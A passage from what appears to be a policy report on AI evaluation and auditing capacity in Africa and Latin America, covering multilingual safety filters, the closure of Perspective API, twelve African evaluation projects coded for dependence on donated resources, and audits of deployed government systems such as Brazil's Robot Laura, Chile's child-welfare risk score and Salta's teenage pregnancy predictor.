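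Filters that take the user's rules as input did better, and most did best when the rules were kept in English. A Kenyan team could therefore write its rules in English and apply them to messages in Swahili. General models again matched or beat the specialised filters, so a ministry that already runs a large open-weight model might not need a separate filter.

The test has 2,307 items in African languages, but only 39 in Nyanja and 74 in Luganda, so the results for those two are less certain. Four volunteers, one each for Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba, checked 20 translated items each. Abdullahi and colleagues used the volunteers' judgments to set a minimum score for automatic translation checks and applied it to all the languages. Bad translation probably accounts for some of the drop from English.

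UbuntuGuard also does not show that local teams can write good rules, because GPT-5 wrote its rules. Tasawong and colleagues came closer to testing whether instructions can make up for missing knowledge. They told three general models to consider the norms of the country concerned when judging requests about local taboos. One, trained on a large amount of Southeast Asian text, improved by 7.3 points in the regional languages, but Llama 3.3 70B got 2.7 points worse and GPT-4o 1.5 points worse. An instruction to respect local norms evidently works only if the model has already learned them. Detailed rules could supply some of that knowledge if someone wrote them.

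Michael Harre makes a broader proposal in the OECD's *From risk to resilience*, a post on the organisation's AI policy site. He argues that developing countries need not wait for national laws, because local teams can use no-code tools, which work through menus and plain text, to build AI applications and set their own rules. His plan has five steps:

1. Decide who may use AI and with which data.
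2. Write the rules together in plain language.
3. Have colleagues spend two minutes checking each output before sharing it.
4. Try to make the system misbehave once a month, and stop it if the risk is high.
5. Respond to breaches in proportion, from a reminder to a temporary loss of access.

These habits are sensible and require few resources. A nurse who reads a chatbot's answers every day may notice mistakes that an annual audit would miss. But most of the rules would govern how staff use AI, and a public chatbot may answer thousands of people without any staff member seeing the replies.

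The evidence in the OECD post is mainly about productivity. A manager at the US National Park Service built a form-filling tool in 45 minutes, a Mexican customs application shortened clearance times, and IKEA retrained its call-centre staff. An Indian farming chatbot is more relevant, but the post describes how farmers use it, not how often it gives harmful advice. None of the examples includes rates of missed harm or false alarms from before and after a team wrote its own rules. A ministry could produce that evidence by labelling 300 messages and running the same filter on them twice, once with its standard rules and once with local ones.

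### Free services that can close

Many organisations send their messages to a free online service instead of running their own filter. The best-known of these services, Perspective, will close on 31 December 2026. Its owner, Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, stopped accepting new users after February and will not help existing users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

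Since 2017, Perspective has scored text for "toxicity", meaning rude or disrespectful language that could make people leave a discussion. It covers 18 languages, none from sub-Saharan Africa. Users of those 18 languages have not had to pay for the tool, maintain it or supply the computing power to run it.

Researchers came to rely heavily on Perspective API. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Jigsaw periodically retrained the model without providing numbered versions that users could return to. When one group of researchers rescored an established set of texts, 49% fewer were labelled toxic. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity test also changed. A regulator comparing a chatbot's results from two years could have mistaken a change in Perspective for a change in the chatbot.

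Nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements after Perspective closes. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which others can use to study how it behaved but not to score new messages.

A downloaded filter avoids these problems because a stored copy of Llama Guard will still give the same scores in five years. But the ministry has to pay for the hardware and keep the system running.

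The choice is harder for African languages because the closed commercial models that did best in AfriGuard are also hosted services. Their owners charge for each message and can change, restrict or withdraw the models. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B and the 270-million-parameter filter are the obvious downloadable candidates. Whichever model a ministry chooses, it should keep a labelled set of its own messages so that it can test a replacement before it has to switch.

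## Twelve African evaluation projects and what they depended on

African researchers who evaluate AI also rely on hosted services, often through credits, which are free allowances for using a company's computers or models. Adan and colleagues coded the joint tests in which Kenya took part, and also examined twelve projects that evaluated AI for African languages, patients or institutions. Open-source tools saved many of these teams a great deal of work, but none of the twelve has reported a lasting supply of money, computing power and model access for repeating its tests.

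### How the study classifies the projects

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, reports and code repositories for work from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. To qualify, a project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions, users or settings, and have published enough detail for the researchers to judge it on at least two of four dimensions:

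- power: who controls the design of the evaluation and the resources it runs on;
- access: on what terms the team gets those resources, and for how long;
- adequacy: whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the setting it is meant to inform;
- independence: whether the team can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue without anyone else's approval.

Power consists of design authority and infrastructure authority, and a team can have one without the other. The stronger form of design authority is framework authority, which lets a team set the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score a response. A team with the weaker form, content authority, adds tasks, data or languages under rules that others have set, as the Kenyan team did with its fraud tasks.

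Adan and colleagues combine the two kinds of authority into four configurations. In "extractive collaboration", outsiders control the resources and most or all of the design. In "dependent innovation", Africans lead the design but do not control the resources. In "constrained independence", they lead the design and control at least some of the resources, but have too few to expand or continue. The fourth configuration is running tests that others designed, which occurred only in the joint exercises.

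Three researchers coded every project separately and then settled their differences by discussion.

| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence of African participants | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint multilingual test (Kenya's part) | External | External | None | Extractive |
| Joint agent test (Kenya's part) | Partial | External | Minimal | Extractive |
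| Georgia Tech and Google test of medical models | External | External | Not assessed | Extractive |
| Barcelona fetal ultrasound study | External | External | Not assessed | Extractive |
| Uhura, science and truthfulness benchmark | African-led | External | Partial | Dependent |
| AfroBench, collection of language tests | African-led | External | Partial | Dependent |
| IrokoBench, reasoning and knowledge benchmark | African-led | External | Partial | Dependent |
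| Kenyan critique of OpenAI's HealthBench | African-led | None used | Of the critique only | Dependent (provisional) |
| Rwandan review of AI in universities | African-led | None used | Of the analysis only | Dependent (provisional) |
| Lelapa AI's InkubaLM, small language model | African-led | Partial | Partial | Constrained |
| Sunbird AI's speech recognition study | African-led | African-led | High | Constrained |
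| SAfriSenti, sentiment analysis of tweets | African-led | African-led | High | Constrained |

The labels fit some projects better than others. The Georgia Tech team took its information on herbal remedies from published papers and World Health Organization guidelines, so it had no African partner. The Kenyan critique and the Rwandan review needed no models or computing power, and their authors did this work without depending on anyone. Adan and colleagues class both as dependent because their authors would need more resources to carry out their proposals.

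Only Uhura and the two joint tests are classified here as safety testing. Five other projects measured capabilities such as translation or speech recognition. The sample is therefore better evidence about evaluation in general than about safety evaluation.

### Benchmarks that ran on donated credits

In *Uhura*, Bayes, Azime and colleagues (2024) translated two English benchmarks into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. One consists of school science questions, and the other, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions about subjects such as health and law. They tested closed models with Inspect, the British government's framework, and open-weight models with the LM Evaluation Harness, a free framework from the non-profit EleutherAI. *Uhura* appeared seven months after Inspect's release and made more substantial use of it for African languages than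 Faruna's test did.

The two frameworks ran and scored the tests, and most of the human effort went into translation. Most languages required translating about 2,000 questions with their answer options, which would take about 170 hours per language at five minutes per question. Bayes and colleagues recruited professional translators through Masakhane, paid them above the local living wage, appointed a coordinator for each language and built their own translation platform.

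OpenAI paid for the development of the datasets and provided credits, and three of the 14 authors worked there. Even so, the team left OpenAI's o1-preview out of one experiment because it cost too much to run. On the science questions, o1-preview scored 99.5% in English and averaged 92% in the African languages. Gemma 2 27B, the best open-weight model, fell from 95% in English to 43% in the African languages. These models date from 2024, and current ones probably do better.

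OpenAI's model scored highest on a benchmark that OpenAI had paid for. Nothing suggests that the money influenced the scores, and the team reported that OpenAI's models were less accurate in African languages. However, part of the gap between the open-weight and closed models may come from the method, because the team scored the open-weight models by which answer option they rated most probable and the closed models by what they wrote. GPT-4's science score in Zulu also appears as 79.2% in one table and 61.2% in another.

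The translated questions also reflect the interests of the people who wrote the originals. One question asks what happens if you fly the US flag at night, and another asks which resource Nevada has led the United States in producing since 1961. The translators objected to a question that called Africa a country. A high score on Uhura is weak evidence that a model gives accurate advice about malaria treatment or land law in Nigeria.

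Adan and colleagues call Uhura African-led because Masakhane researchers designed it, but only two of its 14 authors listed an African university as their affiliation. Two more belonged to the Equiano Institute, a research group focused on Africa, and most of the others worked in Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada or the United States. African leadership affects what a project tests, but it does not mean that a ministry in Abuja or Addis Ababa has evaluators nearby.

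The AfroBench team saved even more work by using existing datasets. Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023) have extended *AfroBench* since its first release, and it now combines 22 datasets covering 15 kinds of task and 64 African languages. The only new dataset tests whether a model can restore missing tone marks and accents, and the team made it easily by removing these marks from existing text. Coverage is still uneven, because about 60% of the languages appear in fewer than five datasets.

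Testing GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro cost about $2,500 each, and testing open-weight models on a hosted service cost another $1,200. Google and OpenAI gave credits, and Microsoft and Canadian public bodies contributed funding. The team could afford only two closed models, so it also published AfroBench-Lite, a cheaper version with seven datasets and 14 African languages.

These fees were small compared with the cost of creating the datasets. At $2,500 a model, testing four new closed models a year would cost a research council $10,000. The council would also need an engineer for part of the year and someone able to interpret the results. If the council paid the fees, the evaluators would no longer need to apply to an AI company for credits, although the company could still close their account.

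*IrokoBench* (2024) tests inference, mathematics and general knowledge in 17 African languages, using human translations. Its team combined support from five sources: a dataset grant from the Lacuna Fund, computing credits from Oracle, access programmes at OpenAI and Google, and a grant from Cohere. Each source had its own application and end date. Applying to five sources leaves a small team less time for research but makes it less dependent on any one of them.

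Other researchers have since run these free benchmarks and published the results. AfroBench includes all three IrokoBench tests, Uhura's science questions and translation data from Sunbird AI. This reuse is good evidence of uptake, but it doesn't show that any government has used the benchmarks.

### Teams that trained and tested their own models

*InkubaLM* (Tonja, Dossou and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model with 0.4 billion parameters for Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Lelapa AI, a South African company, built the model from open datasets and tested it with EleutherAI's framework and parts of IrokoBench. Free tools and data covered most of what the team needed apart from engineers and computing power.

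Training took 16 days on eight A100 chips, or about 3,070 GPU hours. Tonja and colleagues thank Microsoft's AI for Good lab for the credits and say the work "would not have been possible" without them. It is not entirely clear whose machines they used, since Adan and colleagues name Microsoft's cloud and Tonja and colleagues name Google's.

Lelapa's team describes InkubaLM as comparable to much larger models, and it did score highest on Swahili sentiment. On IrokoBench's inference test, which has three possible answers, it scored 33.5%, and on the knowledge test, which has four, it scored 26.2%. Both scores are about what guessing would give. The larger models in the comparison scored 34% to 42% on inference and 23% to 30% on knowledge, which is not far above guessing either. *Lugha-Llama* (2025), a later project on African language models, also tested InkubaLM on the inference task and reported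 an average of 32.9%. Outsiders could check Lelapa's result because both the model and the benchmark were free.

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, started from Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech recognition model. Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025), in *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, trained it further on different amounts of Kinyarwanda speech. They measured the word error rate:

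word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

| Kinyarwanda training speech | Word error rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| None (Whisper as downloaded) | 44.4% | None |
| 1 hour | 47.6% | 3.9 hours |
| 50 hours | 12.5% | 4.5 hours |
| 200 hours | 9.8% | 6.7 hours |
| About 1,400 hours | 7.1% | 20.9 hours |

Before further training, Whisper made more than four errors for every ten words. Training it on 50 hours of transcribed speech took less than five hours and reduced this to about one error for every eight words. Sunbird did not have to collect the recordings, which came from a competition dataset by the Rwandan organisation Digital Umuganda. It needed engineers with a working training procedure, developed over several earlier East African projects, and people who could find and remove 7,000 mislabelled recordings. The test recordings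 had little background noise, so errors would probably be more common on a phone line or in a busy clinic.

The eight Kinyarwanda training runs add up to about 86 hours, not counting testing or the separate Kikuyu model. Adan and colleagues report a total of about 20 GPU hours, which is roughly the length of the longest training run. Even at 86 hours, renting the chips would probably have cost only a few hundred dollars.

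The Kikuyu model was trained on 270 hours of speech and still averaged a word error rate of 30%. When the team examined the worst results, an automatic check flagged 39% of them as having noisy or unclear reference transcripts. The check also flagged very short transcripts with many errors, so the true share of faulty transcripts may be lower. In any evaluation, faulty references make correct answers look wrong, and only someone who knows the language can find them.

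SAfriSenti is the cheapest of these projects. Mabokela, Primus and Celik collected about 116,000 tweets, mostly in five South African languages, and labelled them as positive, neutral or negative. Their 2025 paper, *Advancing sentiment analysis for low-resourced african languages using pre-trained language models*, compares open models on these tweets. According to Adan and colleagues, the team had no dedicated funding and relied on university computers and some paid cloud services. The labelling software was free for academic use. Three native speakers per language labelled the tweets without pay, in batches of 1,000, over almost four months.

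To reduce the volunteers' work, the team had a program label many tweets by their emojis and by words with a known positive or negative meaning. People labelled about 12,000 of the roughly 70,000 tweets in isiZulu and isiXhosa. Because the emojis stayed in the text, a model could learn the program's emoji rule instead of the language. This may partly explain why the best F1 scores were above 77% for these two languages but only above 63% for Sepedi, Sesotho and Setswana, where people had labelled the tweets.

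Adan and colleagues rate SAfriSenti's independence as high, but the project relied on Twitter's academic access programme for its tweets. The team collected them between late 2021 and early 2023, before the company changed its terms. The universities owned the hardware, but repeating the project with new tweets would depend on a foreign company's permission.

### An ultrasound study that needed little hardware

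African teams did not do the analysis in the Barcelona ultrasound study, even though it needed very little computing power, which suggests that a shortage of computing power is not the main barrier. *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings* (Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model trained on scans from Spain would work in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda. According to Adan and colleagues, the model ran on a single consumer gaming graphics card.

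The five countries supplied scans from 120 patients. Researchers in Spain adapted the model to each new setting with scans from a few local patients and did all the analysis. The adapted model scored above 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although 120 patients is a small sample for five countries. Ten co-authors from African institutions were credited with collecting images, but none were credited with design or analysis.

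Adan and colleagues conclude that the African sites lacked a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority. A general lack of expertise is not the whole explanation, because at least one of the five countries had people who work on image analysis. The paper's affiliations include a medical imaging group at Nile University in Egypt and the research division of Intixel, a company in Cairo. Projects also often stay with the people who begin them, and the Barcelona team had the original model, the Spanish training data and the research question.

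African clinics can test models on new patients as well as supply archived images. *Fetal biometry and amniotic fluid volume assessment end-to-end automation using Deep Learning* describes models trained on 172,293 Moroccan ultrasound images and public datasets. The researchers tested the models on new scans of 172 pregnant patients at four Moroccan health centres. The models' measurements differed from the practitioners' by less than expert sonographers usually differ from one another. A health ministry learns more from such a test than from one on archived scans, because the new test includes the equipment, staff and patients of the clinics that would use the model.

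A graphics card would have changed little for a partnership like Barcelona's. The Spanish team could have sent the model and code to one hospital or university in each country, trained someone there to adapt them, and compared the results. This would have taken longer and required paid time for the local teams, but each country would then have had someone able to test the next version.

### Capacity gaps and control gaps

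Adan and colleagues distinguish a capacity gap, a lack of resources, from a control gap, in which evaluators contribute to an evaluation but have no say over its priorities, methods, publication or continuation. Money to pay annotators would let the SAfriSenti team label more tweets, so it mainly faces a capacity gap. Faster computers would not have given the five hospitals a part in the Barcelona analysis.

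The study's central argument is that access without control can reproduce dependency. A company offers credits for a particular project, and the team designs a test to fit the models and amount of use the credits cover. When the credits run out, the team has a publication but cannot test the next model, so it applies again. A team that expects to apply again has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if nobody asks it to soften a result. More credits on the same terms would produce more publications but leave the team dependent on the company.

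The published terms of the access programmes support part of this argument. All twelve projects had their resources for a limited time. Adan and colleagues found no programme that renewed automatically. Amazon's research credits, for instance, last 12 months, and researchers then have to compete for them again. None of the commercial programmes published rules on what researchers may publish.

There is much less evidence that companies influence the results. Adan and colleagues report no case in which a provider withdrew access or blocked a finding. However, they sampled only public work, so any study that a company had stopped would be missing. Documents also cannot show whether a team dropped an awkward test before running it.

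Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition. They rate a team's independence as "partial" if the team controls design and publication but uses infrastructure that someone else can withdraw, so a team that relies on credits cannot score higher, however critical its findings are. They describe the link as a documented pattern in a small number of cases, not a statistical result.

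The kind of model being tested may explain the pattern just as well. Sunbird and the SAfriSenti team, the only two with high independence, tested their own versions of open models and needed no AI company's permission. Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench tested closed commercial models, which evaluators in any country can reach only through the companies' services. Comparing these projects with teams in Germany or Canada would help, because many of those teams use the same credits. Adan and colleagues plan to study evaluators in rich countries, and they note that few academic evaluations anywhere would meet all the minimum conditions in AEF-1, a 2025 standard for independent AI evaluations.

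The coding is also uneven. The stated rule counts credits from a provider as partial control over infrastructure. Adan and colleagues applied it to Lelapa but coded infrastructure as external for Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, which also used credits. One could defend the difference because Lelapa owned the main model it was testing. But if the rule applied equally to every project, the three benchmarks would move to constrained independence, and only the Kenyan critique and the Rwandan review would remain in dependent innovation.

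A foundation can decline to renew a grant, just as a company can decline to renew credits, and the work may stop either way. Adan and colleagues treat grant money as belonging to the evaluator because the funder cannot take it back at will during the grant. Unlike a company, a foundation usually has no product in the test, so grants reduce conflicts of interest more reliably than they secure a project's future.

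### Borrowed resources as a way to begin

An opposing view is that dependence is a normal early stage, after which some people go on to lead their own projects. Requiring full control from the outset could stop projects from starting. InkubaLM, for example, would not have existed without Microsoft's credits.

Sunbird's history partly supports this view. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *Sunbird AI* (2021), the American foundation gave Sunbird $750,000 in general operating support over 36 months from June 2021 and later renewed it. One purpose was to help Sunbird grow from a start-up into a more established organisation. The foundation's *Sunbird AI* (2022) lists a further $40,000 for business planning. Adan and colleagues report that a Hewlett grant paid for the speech study's computing, although Akera and colleagues name no funder.

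Sunbird has since taken on larger projects. It supplies translation technology for a Ugandan government programme to raise rural incomes, according to Sunbird AI's *Artificial Intelligence With Social Impact*. PC Tech Magazine's *Sunbird AI Launches a Multilingual AI Model to Bridge Language Gaps* reports that the organisation launched a language model called Sunflower in 2025. Some of Sunbird's expertise predated the grants. Devex's *Sunbird AI* notes that team members had already helped set up the AI laboratory at Makerere University in Kampala. Because Sunbird now supplies technology to the government, another team would have to test that technology independently.

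Small grants appear in the histories of several other people and institutions. The Kampala Post (2021) listed Lacuna Fund awards for a Masakhane translation project under Jade Abbott and for East African language datasets at Makerere. Abbott later co-authored InkubaLM at Lelapa. The Gates Foundation's *Makerere University College of Computing and Information Sciences* (2024) records a grant of $249,400 over 18 months to develop a benchmark and guidelines for speech recognition in African languages. Within three years, the university had moved from collecting data to designing evaluations. Israel Abebe Azime and Jesujoba Alabi, two of Uhura's lead authors, went on to lead AfriGuard, although both were at a German university when they worked on Uhura.

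Lelapa's model also gave others something to practise on. In 2025 the company and Zindi held a contest to shrink InkubaLM. It drew 490 participants from 61 countries and cut the model's size by 75% (Africanews, 2025). All five winners were African, according to Lelapa AI's *Africa’s First Multilingual Small Language Model (SLM) Gets Even Smaller*. They had evidently learned the skills before entering, so the contest is better evidence that the talent exists than that the open model created it.

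These histories cannot prove that borrowed resources caused the growth, because the people and organisations that succeeded are easy to find, while a team that broke up when its credits ran out may have left no trace. A fairer test would follow everyone who received a small grant or credits in one year and count how many were still evaluating AI in Africa five years later. Neither side's evidence includes such a study.

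The examples suggest that the form of support matters. Sunbird had three years of funding for salaries and general costs and could decide what to work on. Credits pay only for computing or model use, so a team has to find money for salaries elsewhere.

Newer programmes offer both kinds of support. LINGUA Africa offers data projects up to $50,000 in cash and another $50,000 in computing credits, according to ICTworks' *$250,000 for African Language AI Projects*. Microsoft lists awards to organisations in Kenya, Sierra Leone, South Africa and Uganda, including Uganda's Infectious Diseases Institute. Cassava Technologies, an African company that rents out GPUs in its own data centres, and the Rockefeller Foundation have announced wider access for African non-profits. Adan and colleagues found no Cassava programme for AI researchers when they checked in December 2025. The Ford Foundation's *Distributed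 Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* (2025) records a longer commitment of $1 million in core support, until July 2028, for a federation of African language technology start-ups.

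## Audits of AI systems already used by governments

Governments in developing countries already use AI to help decide which families a social worker visits and which benefit payments need a reminder. Many of these systems are statistical models that score each person, and the harm they do depends heavily on how an office uses the score.

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a model can do, such as deceiving people or helping with a cyberattack. Deployment risks arise when an institution uses a system on people. Her examples include credit scores that shut out informal workers and welfare systems that allow no appeal. A model can pass every general safety test and still cause harm of this kind.

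An institution makes several decisions after the developer has finished: whom to score, which score triggers action and what staff do next. If a hospital that is short of nurses raises the score at which an alarm sounds, the same model will alert nurses to fewer of the patients who are getting worse. A welfare office can do similar harm by scoring families who hardly appear in its records, because the lack of records may make them look as if they have no problems.

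Inspect evaluates how a model responds to prompts, so it would not detect either problem. Detecting them requires an audit, which is a structured, independent assessment of one system, with documented findings.

### How few audits there are

*Open Veins of AI Auditing*, an Eticas Foundation survey (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in ten years. The count covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. By the strictest definition, the number falls to between ten and 15. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms. The survey found no fully published audit from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

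These two numbers can't be used to calculate the share of algorithms that have been audited. The 234 algorithms are all in one region, while the audits cover four, and three of the Indian audits tested companies' face and speech recognition services rather than government systems. The researchers who listed the algorithms often could not find out whether a system was still in use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also do not explain how they searched for audits, so they may have missed reports on ministry websites or in local languages. Even if they missed half, the total would be 40 audits in ten years, which is still very few.

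Eticas has a commercial interest in the subject, since the foundation is the non-profit arm of a company that sells audits. Galdon Clavell is also president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Eticas's work is the largest share of the evidence, and the survey recommends that funders require the kind of service Eticas provides. The survey discloses all this. These interests are little reason to doubt the survey's count, but they are a good reason to examine its explanation for that count.

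### Robot Laura in Brazilian hospitals

Robot Laura warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. By 2021 it had processed 8.6 million visits at 40 public and private hospitals and clinics in Brazil. Eticas audited it for the Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to Latin American governments and published the full report as *Robô Laura Auditoria algorítmica* (2021).

The system uses a patient's last five sets of vital signs, along with age, sex, ward and length of stay, to estimate the chance of death in hospital. The developer trained the general model on about 121,000 visits to six hospitals. Doctors at each hospital decide what probability counts as high risk, so the same estimate can count as high risk at one hospital but not at another.

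The company that developed the system cooperated with Eticas, agreeing a plan of analysis and supplying 2,874 anonymised records from one hospital in southern Brazil. Each record contained the system's prediction and what happened to the patient. Eticas interviewed the developers and clinical staff, and analysed the records with Aequitas, a free toolkit that compares a model's predictions and errors across groups of people.

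The system flagged 31.2% of men in the records and 26.2% of women, but only 17.4% of the men and 12.3% of the women died. The developer had designed it to over-predict so that it would miss only 5% to 6% of deaths. The errors differed more by sex among patients aged 18 to 39. In that group, 67.9% of the men it flagged died, compared with 39.3% of the women it flagged. It also missed deaths among these younger women at 1.43 times the comparison rate, above Eticas's limit of 1.25. Eticas recommended warning staff that the system underestimates risk for younger women.

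That warning is based on very few patients. If half of the records were women's, about 177 of the women died, and the system missed about ten of those deaths across all ages. The figure for women aged 18 to 39 may therefore depend on one or two cases. The false alarms are also hard to interpret, because if a nurse responds to an alert and saves the patient, the record looks the same as a false alarm.

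Eticas tested for bias by sex and age, but not by race or income. This omission matters in a country as unequal as Brazil, and the Eticas report itself cites an American system that underestimated how ill Black patients were. The audit also examined version 1.0 of the software, from 2017, although the company was already changing its approach.

The audit used Aequitas, a free tool, to find the differences in error rates. A hospital statistician with the same records could probably repeat that analysis in a few days. The findings on data protection and on how the alerts fitted into nurses' work came from interviews and documents, and Aequitas could not have produced them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the audit informed the company, but they name no resulting change.

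### A risk score for 3.9 million children

Eticas audited a national child-welfare system in 2019 and 2020 and delivered its report in March 2020. The institutions that commissioned the report never released it, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard published the main findings six years later without naming the country.

The details match Chile's Child Alert System, as described in *AI and Inclusion*, a case study by the Latin American digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales. Both systems used 280 variables and data on 3.9 million children. Chilean officials also told Derechos Digitales that the Inter-American Development Bank had paid Eticas to audit Chile's system.

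Every month the model estimates each child's risk and suggests alerts for the 5% with the highest scores. In Chile's pilot, local offices then offered the families help. The score predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family, although officials presented it as a measure of the risk that someone would violate the child's rights. The developers had tried five possible targets and chosen separation because the model predicted it best. With this target, a child who is abused at home but never comes to the agency's attention counts as not at risk.

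The developers reported an "area under the curve" of 0.94. This means that, 94% of the time, a randomly chosen child who was later separated has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the rarity of separation inflates this figure, but the figure does not depend on how rare separation is. It therefore does not measure how many alerts are wrong.

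Separation happened to about three children in 1,000, and the alerts caught 73% of them. For 100,000 children, that works out as follows:

| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only about 4% of the alerts were for children who were later separated. Some of the other 4,781 alerts may well have been for children who needed help, but the chosen target doesn't measure how many. The system also missed 81 of the 300 children who were separated, which a caseworker who was told it was "94% accurate" would not expect.

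Eticas had broad access to the data under a confidentiality agreement, and again used Aequitas. It found several differences between groups:

- The model rated citizens as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, many of whom lack a national identity number and so are probably missing from the records.
- Indigenous children received higher scores than others, although the developers had left indigenous status out of the model.
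- Children with a relative who had passed through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction.
- Scores rose as parents' education and the municipality's average income fell.

Eticas concluded from the last finding that the system in practice detected poverty. The correlation alone does not prove this, because poor children may face more danger. According to Derechos Digitales, the Chilean developers found that deaths and separations were more common in poorer households. However, the agencies that supply the data mostly see families who use public services, so a model trained on their records cannot easily distinguish a child in danger from one whose family is well known to the state.

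The Chilean developers knew that their model was worse at finding at-risk children in richer families. They considered this tolerable because a high score led only to an offer of voluntary help. Derechos Digitales objects that a family may feel stigmatised when a caseworker calls unprompted about a risk to its child.

Aequitas could find the group differences only when used by someone with access to confidential records. Derechos Digitales found several of the same problems in the Chilean system without those records. It used the transparency law to obtain the developers' final report, and from that it identified the choice of target, the heavy reliance on data about mothers and the weaker results for richer families. It also found that the developers had trained the model only on data about children under 16, although the ministry intended to use it for children up to 18.

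Eticas does not know whether anyone acted on its recommendations. Chilean officials told Derechos Digitales that improving the model was not a priority, partly for budget reasons.

### Salta's pregnancy predictions

In 2018 the governor of Salta, a province in northern Argentina, said on television that AI could identify which girls were "86% predestined" to become pregnant as teenagers, five or six years ahead and by name and address. The province had developed the system with Microsoft.

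The Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires examined the teenage pregnancy prediction system without access to it or its data, working from a description of the method that a Microsoft employee had posted on GitHub. The laboratory's critique, a short web text, survives in translation as the AI Incident Database's *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019).

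The laboratory's main finding was that the developer added artificial records to the data before dividing it at random into a training set and a test set, so near-copies of the same girl's record could end up in both. He added them because the data contained far fewer girls who had been pregnant than girls who had not, using a common technique called SMOTE that creates records similar to the real ones.

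Suppose 100 of 1,000 girls had been pregnant, and the developer made eight near-copies of each of their records to balance the groups. If a third of all records then go into the test set, the chance that a given pregnant girl's test record has at least one near-copy in the training set is:

1 − (1/3)^8 ≈ 99.98%

A model could score almost perfectly on these records by memorising them, yet be unable to predict anything about girls not in the records. A press article in the AI Incident Database reports that the developers claimed 98.2% accuracy. The laboratory concluded that nobody could determine the true accuracy from the published work.

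Even with the steps in the right order, the data would have been unsuitable. They came from a survey that asked girls about their current lives and whether they were or had been pregnant. To predict pregnancies five years ahead, the developers would have needed information from five years before each pregnancy. Families also often hide teenage pregnancies, probably more in some social groups than in others.

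Neither a bias toolkit nor a testing framework would have caught the mistake, because both take the test data as given. Someone with the survey data could have used free machine-learning software to repeat the test in the right order, but only after noticing the problem in the code. Because the code was open, people could find the problem without the data, and other GitHub users had independently reported much the same fault.

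Galdon Clavell and Magaard count this as an independent audit, but the article they cite, by Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda (2023) in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos*, is a philosophical discussion of the case. In its own text, the laboratory critiques a published method, and it could not examine how officials used the predictions or what happened to the girls. Neither the laboratory nor Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the province corrected the model.

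### GIZ's thirteen assessments

Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas assessed 13 AI projects in Africa, India and Indonesia with FAIR Forward, a programme of the German development agency GIZ. The projects included a landslide warning system in Rwanda, a chatbot for finding government services in Kenya and crop mapping in the Indian state of Telangana. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not call the assessments audits, because Eticas used a lighter method adapted to GIZ's needs.

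Each assessment began with a questionnaire and a call to agree on its scope. Eticas then analysed the project and held a detailed session with the developers and local experts. It looked for bias, privacy problems, unreliable results, weak governance and openings for misuse, and finished with a report on the risks and how to reduce them. The developers shared their documents, code, training data and models.

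Most projects were at an early stage, when problems are easy to fix. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields from photographs, auditors recommended balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before publishing any records. A chatbot that advises farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar had good checks on its answers, but no structured defence against prompts designed to trick it and no plan for dealing with AI failures. It was also unclear who would be responsible for wrong advice, since several organisations supplied the data, models and services.

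GIZ and Eticas published the method in 2024 as a free guide with question sets, templates and worked examples. The Inter-American Development Bank also offers a free audit manual, *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems* (Aránguiz Villagrán, 2022). Such guides are closer to what a ministry needs than a software library is, because they help an evaluator decide what to ask.

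The guide is still untested as a substitute for experienced auditors. Eticas carried out all 13 assessments, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard name no team that has used the guide without Eticas. They attribute the low cost partly to Eticas's experience from several hundred earlier audits and assessments, which a new team would not have. They also report that the developers took action, but not how many recommendations each project carried out. According to the guide, carrying out recommendations depends on a team's commitment and resources.

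### GobLab's tools in Chile

Chile has the best-documented case of a domestic group making its own free tools for public agencies. GobLab, a lab at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Santiago, has assessed bias and transparency in more than a dozen models already in use in the public sector since 2021, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. The *Informe nacional de Chile* cites a 2024 count of 117 public algorithms, so GobLab has probably examined a little over a tenth of them.

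GobLab works with the agencies and publishes summaries instead of full audit reports. According to Derechos Digitales, GobLab also built the Child Alert model with Auckland University of Technology. That experience helps it understand how agencies work, but it is not an outside inspector.

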